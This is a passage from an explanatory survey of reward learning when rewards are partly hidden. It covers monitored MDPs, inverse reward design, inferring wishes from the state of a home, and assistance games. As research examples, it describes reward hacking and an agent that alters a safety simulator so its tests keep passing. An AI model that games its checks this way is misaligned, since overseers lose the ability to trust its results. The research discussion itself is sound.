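The main test was a grid with gold, a treasure, a snake and some squares whose reward of −10 the agent could never see. It could see other rewards only while the monitor was on, which carried a penalty of 0.2 per step. The monitor started each episode on or off at random, and the agent could switch it by pressing a button. The algorithm learned to reach the treasure while avoiding both the snake and the squares with hidden rewards, even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time while on, although learning then took much longer. When the researchers gave the agent a correct model of the monitor in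 advance, it needed about 30% fewer steps. The equivalent for a household robot would be knowing its overseer's working hours before learning what she wants.

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) designed the comparison method for problems like the corridor with two coins. It repeatedly heads for whatever it has tried least, and it kept visiting the hidden squares because nothing corrected its random first guess about their value. Kazemipour and colleagues point out that it would eventually have found the cautious policy too if it had started with pessimistic guesses. The hidden squares carried a penalty of 10, so caution could only help in this test. If they had held a reward instead, the new algorithm would have avoided them too.

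The new algorithm did better than the older one on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five. The researchers tuned its settings by hand for each environment.

They also proved the first limit on how long learning takes in a monitored MDP. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's worst-case value is within ε of the best achievable at all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that number is

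(states × actions × longest episode) / (ε³ × (1 − γ)⁵ × ρ)

Here γ is the discount factor and ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If the overseer looks up one time in 20 instead of every time, the limit becomes 20 times as large. The researchers showed that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. The other factors make the limit far too large to predict real learning times, since raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100,000. The guarantee covers only the worst-case value, so it holds even if an agent ignores a treasure.

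### Guessing from similar situations

The algorithm relies on counting visits to every state, which is impossible in most homes, and it treats each unseen reward as unrelated to the others. A person would assume that plants in the spare room need water like those in the kitchen. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026; first released in 2025) tested whether a neural network could make such guesses.

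Their simulated robot looked after eight plants in a room of 100 squares. Its reward was 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for wetting the floor. The room has more than 10²¹ possible states, too many for a table of rewards, so the robot trained a neural network as its reward model, using only the rewards it saw.

In one experiment, the robot could see rewards only in the left half of the room, but it learned to water the plants on both sides about equally well. The task is formally unsolvable because the definition of a solvable task allows for every possible combination of hidden rewards, and nothing the robot observes rules out that watering on the right is bad. The network in effect treats things that look alike as having similar rewards, which was correct in this experiment.

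The researchers then put cacti in the right half, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The robot never saw this penalty and watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although the two looked different. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this *overgeneralisation*. They measure it by dividing the reward model's average squared error where rewards are hidden by its error where they are visible. The ratio was 1.004 in the room with only ordinary plants and over two billion in the room with cacti. The second ratio is so large partly because the model was very accurate on the left, since an error of 1 divided by an error of 0.0000000005 is already two billion. A robot that checked its reward model only where it could see rewards would have found almost no mistakes.

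To make the robot more careful, the researchers trained 500 reward models on the same visible rewards, each from a different random start. The models tend to predict similar rewards for familiar things but may predict different ones for unfamiliar things. The robot's planner repeatedly draws N models at random and improves the policy according to the average of the k that give it the lowest scores. With k = N, the robot isn't cautious at all, while "1-of-10" planning uses only the lowest-scoring model in each draw of ten.

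This time the left half contained both plants and cacti, and the right half also had kinds of plant that the robot had never encountered. With a single reward model, the robot watered one new kind about four times per episode, more often than it watered the ordinary plants on the left. The network represented each kind as three digits, each zero or one, and this kind's digits were the exact opposite of a cactus's. The researchers suggest that the model therefore treated it as a "super-plant". With 5-of-10 or 1-of-10 planning, the robot watered that kind only about a fifth as often, but watered the ordinary plants on the unmonitored side about 16% more often than before.

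Learned caution is thus more selective than the minimax rule, which would have kept the robot from watering anything on the right. But it depends on the models' predictions differing where they are wrong. In the garden experiment, the robot had seen the penalty for watering cacti, so the result doesn't show that using 500 models would have kept it from watering them if it had seen only ordinary plants. If all the models had predicted the same reward for watering a cactus as for watering an ordinary plant, the robot would have watered the cactus even when following the most pessimistic model. Caution can also be a mistake, since some unfamiliar plants need water.

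### When the monitor shows a false reward

All these methods assume a *truthful* monitor, which shows either the true reward or ⊥. Kazemipour and colleagues make this assumption to rule out cases such as a monitor that always shows 0.

An example from Parisi and colleagues shows how a false reward can mislead an agent. The agent moves between places A, B and C. A round trip between B and C earns +1 one way and −1 the other, for a total of 0. A round trip between A and B earns +2 and −10, for a total of −8. If the monitor limits every reward to between −1 and +1, as is common in reinforcement learning, both trips appear to earn 0, and the agent cannot learn which is worse, however much experience it gets.

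An agent that records missing rewards as 0 is in effect using a monitor that reports false rewards. In the same example, it could ask to see only the +2, record the −10 as 0, and conclude that the trip between A and B earns 2. A household robot could easily make this mistake by treating its overseer's silence as a reward of 0.

Random errors do less harm than systematic ones. If an overseer presses the wrong button 10% of the time, a true reward of +1 averages 0.8 and a true −1 averages −0.8, so good actions still look better than bad ones. But if an overseer can never see behind a cupboard door, the errors are systematic, and more data makes the agent more confident in them.

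People also break the assumption without making mistakes. The volunteers who trained virtual dogs praised or criticised the same step depending on how well the dog had done before, so their feedback was not a fixed reward that they either showed or withheld. Monitored MDPs therefore describe feedback from a soil sensor better than feedback from a person.

Parisi and colleagues suggest that a monitor may not strictly need to show the agent true rewards. Designers know how to add rewards that guide an agent without changing which policy is best, and a monitor that altered rewards only in this way would be harmless. For other false rewards, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the agent could keep a probability distribution over the true reward rather than trust the number it sees. Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave noisy and deliberately misleading rewards to future work. A reward function that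 a designer writes in advance can also give false rewards, because it assigns a number to every situation, including those the designer never considered.

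## Treating a written reward function as a clue to its designer's wishes

A designer usually writes a reward function with certain situations in mind and checks that it works in those. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that crosses lawns and dirt paths to reach a target. Its designer rewards it for getting there quickly and penalises grass. She never considers lava, so nothing in the reward function keeps the robot out of it.

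*Inverse reward design* works back from the written function, the proxy reward, to the designer's objective. It assumes that she is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces in her training environment does well by her true objective. The robot should therefore treat the proxy only as evidence about which behaviour is good in that environment. Two objectives that call for the same behaviour there explain the proxy equally well, even if only one of them assigns the same rewards as the proxy.

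People interpret speech in a similar way. If someone says "some of the apples are red", listeners usually conclude that not all are, because the speaker could have said "all". The robot likewise has to consider what else the designer could have written.

### From the proxy to the objective

The method describes behaviour by its *features*, such as how many grass squares the robot crosses. A reward function gives each feature a weight, and the total reward is the sum of each weight times its feature. Let *v* be the weights the designer wrote and *w* a candidate for her true weights. F(*v*) stands for the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows *v* in the training environment. The likelihood of the proxy is then

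P(*v* | *w*) = exp(β × *w*·F(*v*)) / Z(*w*)

where *w*·F(*v*) is how much that behaviour is worth under *w*. This is the earlier formula for choosing among options, with reward functions as the options and β as before. By Bayes' rule, the posterior, or updated probability, is

P(*w* | *v*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β × *w*·F(*v*)) / Z(*w*)

The normalising constant Z(*w*) is the sum of exp(β × *w*·F(*u*)) over every proxy *u* she could have written. The robot can't leave it out, because it differs between objectives. Without it, an objective that gave every behaviour a high score would seem to explain any proxy.

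Z(*w*) is hard to compute because there are usually infinitely many possible proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to find the behaviour that each one produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One adds up a random sample of proxies, together with the candidate *w* itself. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all possible courses of behaviour. With the second, the robot in effect works out what the proxy would make it do in training, treats this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and applies inverse reinforcement learning to those demonstrations.

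### A small world with lava

Suppose the training environment has two routes to the target, one over four dirt squares and one over two grass squares. The target is worth 10 and each dirt square −1. The robot considers two possible true weights for grass, −3 and −1, and three for lava, −10, 0 and 10, all equally likely. The designer's proxy gives grass −3 and lava 0, so the robot takes the dirt route, which scores 6, rather than the grass route, which scores 4. To simplify the calculation, suppose the designer's only alternative was a proxy that leads the robot over the grass, and β = 1.

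If grass is truly worth −3, she would write this proxy with probability e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴), or about 0.88. If grass is worth −1, the grass route is worth 8, and the probability falls to about 0.12. The proxy therefore raises the probability that grass is worth −3 from 0.5 to 0.88. Neither route contains lava, so its weight doesn't affect these figures, and each of its three possible values keeps a probability of one third.

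The robot then goes to work somewhere with a short cut across one dirt square and one lava square.

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | −1 | 9 | 19 | 9 | −1 |
| Four dirt squares | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A robot that interprets the proxy literally takes the short cut. So does one that maximises the average reward over the possible objectives, because averaging removes the information about how much they disagree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use *risk-averse planning*. The robot samples objectives from the posterior and applies the minimax rule to them, so it takes the dirt route.

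Comparing worst cases requires a common zero point. Suppose routes A and B score 6 and 5 under one objective, and 4 and 8 under another. B has the better worst case. Adding 10 to both scores under the second objective doesn't change which route is better under that objective, but now A has the better worst case. Of the three zero points the researchers tried, the average behaviour in training worked best. They also got more reliable results by taking the worst objective separately at each step. A small sample of objectives then has to include only one that penalises lava, rather than one that penalises every dangerous terrain at once.

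### Experiments in Lavaland

The researchers tested the method on grid maps they called Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured how often the robot touched lava.

In two simple versions, the robot's features were enough to tell lava from other terrain. One version added lava to the test maps. In the other, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in testing one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot couldn't tell which sensor the designer meant it to use, so it went to the target that both sensors identified. In both versions, it touched lava less often than a robot that followed the proxy reward literally.

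A harder version had no feature for lava. Instead, the robot saw 50 numbers for each square, which varied with the terrain. The designer wanted to give the target +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2, and she turned these values into a proxy in one of two ways. When she fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, the robot still avoided lava, much as it had in the simple versions. When she trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse, because the classifier had to give lava one of those labels and sometimes labelled it "target". Inverse reward design can make the robot cautious about lava only if lava still looks unusual in the data the robot reasons about.

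These results barely measure the downside of caution, since a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The designers were also simulated, and in the simple versions the proxies were random.

### What the agent must know about the designer

The method requires an agent to have a world model of both the environment where the designer tested her proxy and the one where the agent now works. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the training environment contained the lava short cut. It would conclude that the designer had watched it cross the lava and was satisfied. In the example above, the probability that lava is worth −10 would drop from one third to about 0.0005. A sample of 100 objectives would then have about a 95% chance of containing none that penalises lava, in which case the robot would drive in despite its risk-averse planning. The opposite mistake does less harm. If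 the designer did test the short cut and the "lava" is only red paving, a robot that doesn't know about the test takes the dirt route and loses 3 points per trip.

The method also assumes that the proxy worked reasonably well in training. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), asked 30 people with expertise in reinforcement learning to write rewards for a simulated creature on a small grid. Its task was to spend as little time hungry as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The right behaviour resulted from 83% of the reward functions when food and water were in adjacent corners, but from only 47% when they were in opposite corners. This difference supports the view that what a reward function reveals about its designer's wishes depends on the environment it was meant for.

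However, 17% of the experts failed even in the easy layout, mostly because they ranked how good each condition was and forgot that rewards add up over time. One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink for ever. Under inverse reward design, the rewards would be evidence that the expert wanted a creature that does this. A feedback model that treated the numbers as a ranking would correctly infer that the best condition is to be neither hungry nor thirsty.

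A proxy may also work only with the learning algorithm that the designer used to test it. Booth and colleagues found a reward function that worked well with one common algorithm but led to almost no learning with another. An agent that assumes the wrong algorithm will therefore misjudge the behaviour the designer saw.

Language models now write reward functions too, and these proxies can also fail in the training environment. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a policy with it and revises it. One simulated robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Contact force is hard to see in a video, so a designer might approve the policy without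 noticing. Inverse reward design would then treat the pressure as part of what she wanted.

The harm from a wrong model of the designer depends on the kind of error. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error of the worst possible kind can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. But under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming a person makes only random mistakes did much more damage than the person's actual irrationality. An agent that knows a designer's predictable bad habits can therefore get good evidence from that designer.

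### Caution and paralysis

Avoiding lava was easy in the example because there was a safe way round. Suppose every route crosses one square of something new. In the worst case, even the short cut is worth −1, so the robot does better to stay where it is and earn 0. In a real garden almost everything is new in some respect, including wet leaves and a hose left on the path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold".

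They expect the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for choosing those questions. In its example, Alice wants a program to buy her cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the program picks the best flight on offer, a nonstop one for $7. She can do this without mentioning overnight flights, and the program later buys one. The active method would have asked her to choose between two reward functions, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice would show that she is willing to pay to avoid flying overnight.

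In simulations, this kind of choice from a small set led to better decisions in new environments than the original method after as few as five questions. But the designer answers by looking at behaviour in the training environment, so her answers can't reveal the value of lava if that environment has none. The method can also assign high probability to a wrong objective. When Mindermann and colleagues restricted it to objectives that were weighted sums of features, although the true one also depended on combinations of features, its uncertainty fell but its decisions were still poor. A robot can avoid the first problem by stopping in front of unfamiliar ground and asking about it, if someone is there to answer.

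A designer can reduce surprises by using more training environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents a method that lets her write a separate proxy reward for each one. The agent treats the proxies as independent evidence about a single objective, so she doesn't have to find one function that works in all of them.

Another remedy is to limit how bad the agent's worst case can be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a *reference policy*, which represents familiar behaviour. They assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy in the situations that this policy visits. If the agent switches to a new policy, its true reward improves, in standard deviations, by at least

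r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

where G is the improvement in the proxy and D measures how much the situations it visits differ from those under the reference policy. With G = 1 and D = 2, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees an improvement of 0.46. With a correlation of 0.4 the guarantee is −0.52, so the new policy could be worse than the old one. The agent can therefore depart further from familiar behaviour when the proxy is more trustworthy.

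The guarantee doesn't cover situations that the reference policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad, so the agent still has reason to avoid lava. Liu and colleagues recognise that avoiding unvisited situations can make an agent too cautious, and they offer a version in which the reward must be a weighted sum of known features. In simulations of traffic and a pandemic, this version had the best worst-case results when the list of features was right, but it lost its advantage when the true reward included features missing from the list. Even a list that includes a feature for lava doesn't give that feature's weight, and an agent whose list omits it may treat lava as ordinary ground.

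An agent in doubt can also do something familiar instead of stopping. With Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' best zero point, the robot did roughly this, as it tended to return to the kind of behaviour it had learned in training. This works well when the new surroundings resemble the old ones, but otherwise the familiar behaviour may be impossible or unsafe. Of these remedies, only asking lets the robot find out whether the new thing is lava or gold.

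### When a proxy rewards a step on the way

Without caution, even a small mistake in a proxy can ruin the result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses proxies that reward a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. Designers often add such rewards to speed up learning. In Booth and colleagues' study, 97% of the experts did something similar, although the available algorithms could learn the task without it.

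Their example has three states and can be pictured as a robot tending a fruit tree. Each day of waiting is worth 0 and has a 1% chance that the fruit is ripe and the robot can climb a ladder. A day on the ladder is worth −1. The next day the robot can either pick the fruit, which is worth 100, and go back to waiting, or stay on the ladder. If it always picks the fruit, it earns about 0.97 a day on average.

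Now suppose the designer writes a reward of +5 for being on the ladder, because climbing it leads to fruit. Under this proxy, picking the fruit earns about 1.03 a day and staying on the ladder earns 5, so the robot stays on the ladder forever. Its true reward is then −1 a day, the worst possible average.

The researchers describe such a proxy as a mixture of true reward and *value*, the future reward expected from a state. In the fruit example, value makes up only about 6% of the mixture. They prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, maximising the proxy gives the worst possible result if the final reward is large enough and the chance of getting from waiting to the ladder is small enough.

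The theorem covers only this three-state example. The researchers expect similar failures wherever the agent can rarely reach high-reward states but can often visit states that promise a high reward and are themselves worth much less than average. Agents trained with a learned reward in Montezuma's Revenge failed this way when they stopped at the top of a ladder they had to climb to get a key. Completing the level ended the game, while they could keep collecting reward on the ladder indefinitely.

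The same mistake can occur when a reward is learned from people's comparisons rather than written by a designer. Suppose people compare single steps by the immediate reward plus the future reward they expect to follow, but the learning method assumes that they consider only the immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. In the fruit example, an agent that maximised this reward would stay on the ladder if the fruit were worth more than about 1.01.

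These theorems assume that the agent maximises the proxy. An agent that stays uncertain about the true reward could do better if it considers that the designer may have rewarded the ladder only as a step towards the fruit. Suppose she tested the robot with a ladder it couldn't stay on. Both readings of the +5 then fit the proxy, so a day on the ladder could be worth 5 or −1. In the worst case, staying on the ladder is worth −1 a day and picking the fruit is worth 0.97, so a risk-averse robot picks the fruit. A robot that gave both readings equal probability and maximised the average would stay on the ladder, since that is worth 2 a day on average and picking the fruit only 1.

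### Objectives fixed in advance

Correcting the ladder reward fixes one mistake, but a capable agent may find others. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer would have to provide to rule out all the disastrous ones in advance. They imagine an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and must minimise power cuts and pass safety simulations. Most power cuts happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

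Their theorem concerns a proxy that scores only outcomes and is fixed before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and maximises the proxy. Two further assumptions are that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, and that good outcomes are no easier or harder to bring about than bad ones. A result counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold, which is at most what the designer could expect from a policy chosen without any information. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

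K / p

bits of information about the true objective. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome has the highest chance. K is larger when an agent pursuing an arbitrary goal would do much worse than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the corresponding figure for an arbitrary goal is 0.001, K is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the designer must provide at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is quite feasible. The researchers think the real requirement for a software agent would be prohibitive. They suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to describe millions or billions of them because most would be unattainable. These figures are illustrations rather than measurements, and how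 much the theorem matters in practice depends on them.

It also depends on how much the agent can generalise. If an agent learns that one blackout is bad, it should expect other blackouts to be bad too. A second theorem covers groups of outcomes that share a value. It gives the same kind of limit, with p as the chance of reaching a whole group. Generalising within a group doesn't help much if its members tend to be possible or impossible together, which the researchers think is likely. But real preferences may have more structure than these separate groups, and the theorem doesn't cover other kinds of generalisation.

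A third theorem shows that a weak agent can benefit from a poor proxy. No matter how few bits the designer provides, some proxy will let the agent do better than an uninformed policy, as long as the agent stays close enough to uninformed behaviour. The result holds when there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and when some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others.

An agent that keeps a probability distribution over objectives can still fall under the main theorem. If it infers the distribution once and then maximises the average reward over it, it gives each outcome a fixed score. The same is true if it gives each outcome the lowest score assigned by any objective in a fixed sample. In both cases, its only information about this particular designer's wishes comes from the proxy she wrote.

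The agent may need far less information from its designer up front if it can keep learning what she wants. The division by p arises because the designer has to plan for outcomes that may prove impossible. An agent that first learns which outcomes are possible could ask only about those, which in the simplest version of the researchers' model would reduce the 4 million bits to about 4. Marklund and colleagues don't prove that such an agent would be safe, but they identify three ways it could learn more: the designer can comment on what it does, it can ask her about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can look for evidence of her wishes in the environment.

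## Inferring wishes without any reward by using a world model

An agent can learn about its overseer's wishes before she gives it any reward. The state of her home shows what she has taken care of, she can judge behaviour that the agent has only imagined, and her own actions suggest what she is trying to do. The agent needs a world model to tell which features of the home she is responsible for, to show her plausible behaviour to judge, and to work out which goals her actions would serve.

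### Evidence in an intact vase

Alice asks a robot to go to the purple door and forgets to say that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that the robot still has evidence that she cares about the vase. Alice has been walking around this room, and the vase breaks easily, so it would probably be broken by now if she didn't care about it.

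Their method, *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past* (RLSP), asks how likely each objective makes the state that the robot finds. Many different pasts could have led to that state, so the method adds up their probabilities:

P(*s*₀ | objective) = Σ P(*s*₋T, *a*₋T, …, *s*₋₁, *a*₋₁, *s*₀ | objective)

Here *s*₀ is the state that the robot finds, and the sum covers every sequence of states *s* and actions *a* over the previous T steps that ends in *s*₀. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first state, multiplied at each step by the probability that Alice would choose that action and the probability that the action would lead to the next state. The world model gives the next-state probabilities. A model of Alice gives the action probabilities, using the earlier formula for choosing among options, so she usually picks actions with a high long-term value.

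Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, and each time she could either walk straight through the vase or go round it. The straight route is worth 5 to her and the longer one 4, but if she minds breaking the vase, the straight route is worth only 2. With β = 1, and with each crossing treated as a separate choice, she goes round with probability 0.27 if she doesn't mind and 0.88 if she does. The vase is intact only if she went round all five times, which has a probability of about 0.001 if she doesn't mind and 0.53 if she does. If both objectives were equally likely at first, seeing the vase intact raises the probability that she minds to over 0.99.

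A carpet on the straight route would provide no such evidence, because it looks the same whether or not she walked on it. Both kinds of past are consistent with how the carpet looks, and their probabilities add up to 1 under either objective.

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds. In most of them, the robot had a stated reward that left out something Alice wanted, and it maximised a weighted sum of the stated reward and the inferred one. They compared this robot with one that followed only the stated reward, one that also avoided changing the room, and one that also avoided making any state unreachable.

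| Test | Stated reward only | Avoid changes | Keep states reachable | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare a vase on the way to a door | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Spare a moving toy train | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Pick apples without being told to | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Put a battery in the train without being told to | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
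| Spare a vase far from Alice's route | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

The robot that avoided changes broke the toy train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. In the apple test, RLSP inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted more apples picked. In the battery test, one battery was gone and the train was still running, so RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because the room would have been in almost the same state if she did.

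RLSP broke the distant vase because Alice would never have passed it, whether or not she cared about it, so the intact vase was no evidence of her preferences. In that test, the robot knew where she had started. When the researchers instead told it that she could have started anywhere, it considered pasts in which her shortest route led through the vase, and it avoided the vase.

The robot must also assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it has little evidence about what she wants. If it assumes too long a time, the intact vase becomes stronger evidence that she cares about it, but the apples become weaker evidence that she wants apples, since she would have picked more than two in 100 steps if she wanted them much. In these tests, a robot that assumed the wrong time mostly did no worse than one that followed only the stated reward.

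The researchers gave RLSP a correct world model and a list of relevant features, which a real robot wouldn't have. If a robot's model wrongly predicted that vases survive being knocked over, the robot would learn nothing from an intact vase. If the model left out the fact that dust settles by itself, the robot might conclude that someone had put it there on purpose.

A wrong model of the person is just as harmful. If Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, a robot that ignores his lack of time could infer that he likes the mess. People may also want things that their actions didn't bring about. For example, Shah and colleagues note that RLSP would not infer that anyone wants oxygen in the atmosphere.

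### Simulating the past with learned models

RLSP computes its sum exactly, which requires a table of every possible state. A robot with continuously moving joints has no such table. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced it with neural networks. Their method, Deep RLSP, repeats three steps:

1. Starting from the observed state, it simulates backwards to guess what the person did and which states came before.
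2. From the earliest of those states, it simulates forwards, using the policy that is best under its current estimate of the reward.
3. It raises the reward for features that were more common in the backward simulation and lowers it for those that were more common in the forward one.

Suppose the current estimate assigns a higher value to broken vases than to intact ones, but the vase in the room is intact. The vase ends up broken in the forward simulation but is intact in the backward simulation, so the third step raises the estimated value of intact vases. The estimate stops changing when the two simulations match.

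Deep RLSP simulates backwards using two networks, trained on forward simulations, that predict the previous action and the previous state. A third network learns the features from unlabelled experience, because a single state contains too little information to show which features matter.

The researchers tested Deep RLSP on simulated robots. They trained a program on the true reward, took states from its behaviour, and gave Deep RLSP only those states. *Resemblance*, a simpler method, ignores the past and rewards the robot for staying similar to the observed state. GAIL, an established imitation method, also received the action taken in each state and the next state. The table shows the average true reward each method earned from one observed state.

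| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemblance | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hop, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

The resemblance method did better than Deep RLSP in three of the four tasks. A state includes the speed of every joint, so a snapshot of a running robot already contains most of what defines running. Deep RLSP, which simulates the past, was more useful for unusual skills. It learned from a single state to balance a two-legged robot on its front leg, though the robot sometimes fell over. Neither the resemblance method nor a variant of it produced anything similar. Deep RLSP needed 50 states to copy a jumping style closely. The researchers judged both skills by watching videos.

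Errors in the backward models limited the method. They accumulate with each simulated step, so Lindner and colleagues looked back no more than ten steps in the balancing task, and they suspect that this is why the robot fell. In the pole task, random movements made the pole fall so quickly that the backward model's training data included no balanced poles, and the researchers had to add examples from an expert. Another problem is that several people usually live in a home, and Deep RLSP would treat a compromise between them as one person's wish.

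### Judging behaviour that never happened

The state of a home is little evidence of what its owner would want in situations that have never arisen there. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to ask the overseer about such situations before the agent acts. The method, ReQueST, first learns a world model from recorded experience. It uses this model to generate short clips of imagined behaviour, and the overseer marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The marks train a reward model made of four neural networks. Apart from a few labelled demonstrations at the start, all her feedback is on imagined behaviour. She can stop when she is satisfied with what the reward model has learned, and the agent starts work only after that.

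ReQueST chooses each clip by maximising

J(clip) + λ × log P(clip)

where J measures how useful the clip would be, P is its probability under the world model, and λ sets how much realism matters. The method uses four versions of J and generates a clip for each one. The table shows what they produced in a car-racing game.

| What J favours | Purpose | Typical clip |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the four networks | Settle uncertain cases | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
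| High predicted reward | Find behaviour that the reward model overrates | The car follows the road round a bend |
| Low predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe behaviour | The car leaves the road as fast as possible |
| Difference from earlier clips | Cover more kinds of behaviour | The car stands still |

Suppose one clip shows a saucepan flying across the kitchen, with J = 5 and log P = −30, and another shows it tipping over, with J = 3 and log P = −4. If λ is 0, the robot asks about the flying saucepan. If λ is 0.1, the scores are 2 and 2.6, so it asks about the more realistic accident.

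Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated overseers. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map without entering a trap. It started near the goal in training and near the trap in testing. Agents trained on labels for only their real behaviour rarely encountered the trap in training, and in testing they entered it 75% of the time. ReQueST could query the overseer about any point on the map. Its reward model learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap.

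The clips also exposed a mistake in the reward model, which at first predicted that positions beyond the goal would be better than the goal. ReQueST therefore generated clips of the agent in the far corner, the overseer marked them as neutral, and the prediction improved before the agent had acted on it.

When test conditions matched training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods in this task and in a digit-recognition task, and sometimes did worse. It still did better in the racing game, where the conditions already matched, mainly because the other methods rarely left the road and so learned little about unsafe driving. The best value of λ also depended on the task. Unrealistic clips were essential for finding the trap, but clips consistent with the world model worked best in the racing game.

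*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with real people. The agent had to eat three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the world model, but only 10 hours judging clips the model generated, which they did by drawing a curve of how good each moment was. The agent ate two of the three apples on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning. Most of the falls in its training were by contractors exploring the arena. When the researchers removed all recordings with falls and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe as before.

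The contractors were told to give higher rewards the closer the agent was to an apple. An agent that maximised those rewards would have stood beside the apple for ever, like the robot on the ladder. So the researchers had to program a bonus of 100 whenever a nearby apple suddenly disappeared, because that meant the agent had eaten it.

ReQueST can fail if its world model is wrong. If the model predicts that a saucepan will slide when it would really tip over, the overseer may approve a clip of the saucepan sliding. The robot then plans with the same model and spills the soup. ReQueST also can't generate queries about anything its world model can't generate. In the digit test, the agent had to recognise digits that were missing from its training environment, but the researchers had trained the generator on all ten digits. In the map test, they wrote the world model by hand. These results therefore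 don't show that ReQueST would have generated queries about lava if its world model had been trained only on grass and dirt.

ReQueST also assumes that the overseer can judge what she sees. Reddy and colleagues doubt she could do this for tasks such as managing a public transport system, where consequences take a long time to appear.

### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

An overseer who is busy with her own work may have no time to judge clips, but the agent can watch what she does. An *assistance game* is a formal model of this situation. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows the parameters θ that describe her goal. In the version that Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, use, both try to maximise the expected value of

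Σ γ^(t−1) × R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜᴴ, *a*ₜᴿ; θ)

where *s*ₜ is the state at step t, *a*ₜᴴ is the person's action, *a*ₜᴿ is the assistant's, and γ is the discount factor. Earlier work called the same idea *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*.

The assistant's success depends on whether the person's real goal is met, so it gains nothing by deceiving her, for example by hiding dust under the rug. It also has a reason to find out what she wants and to do the parts of the job that she isn't doing.

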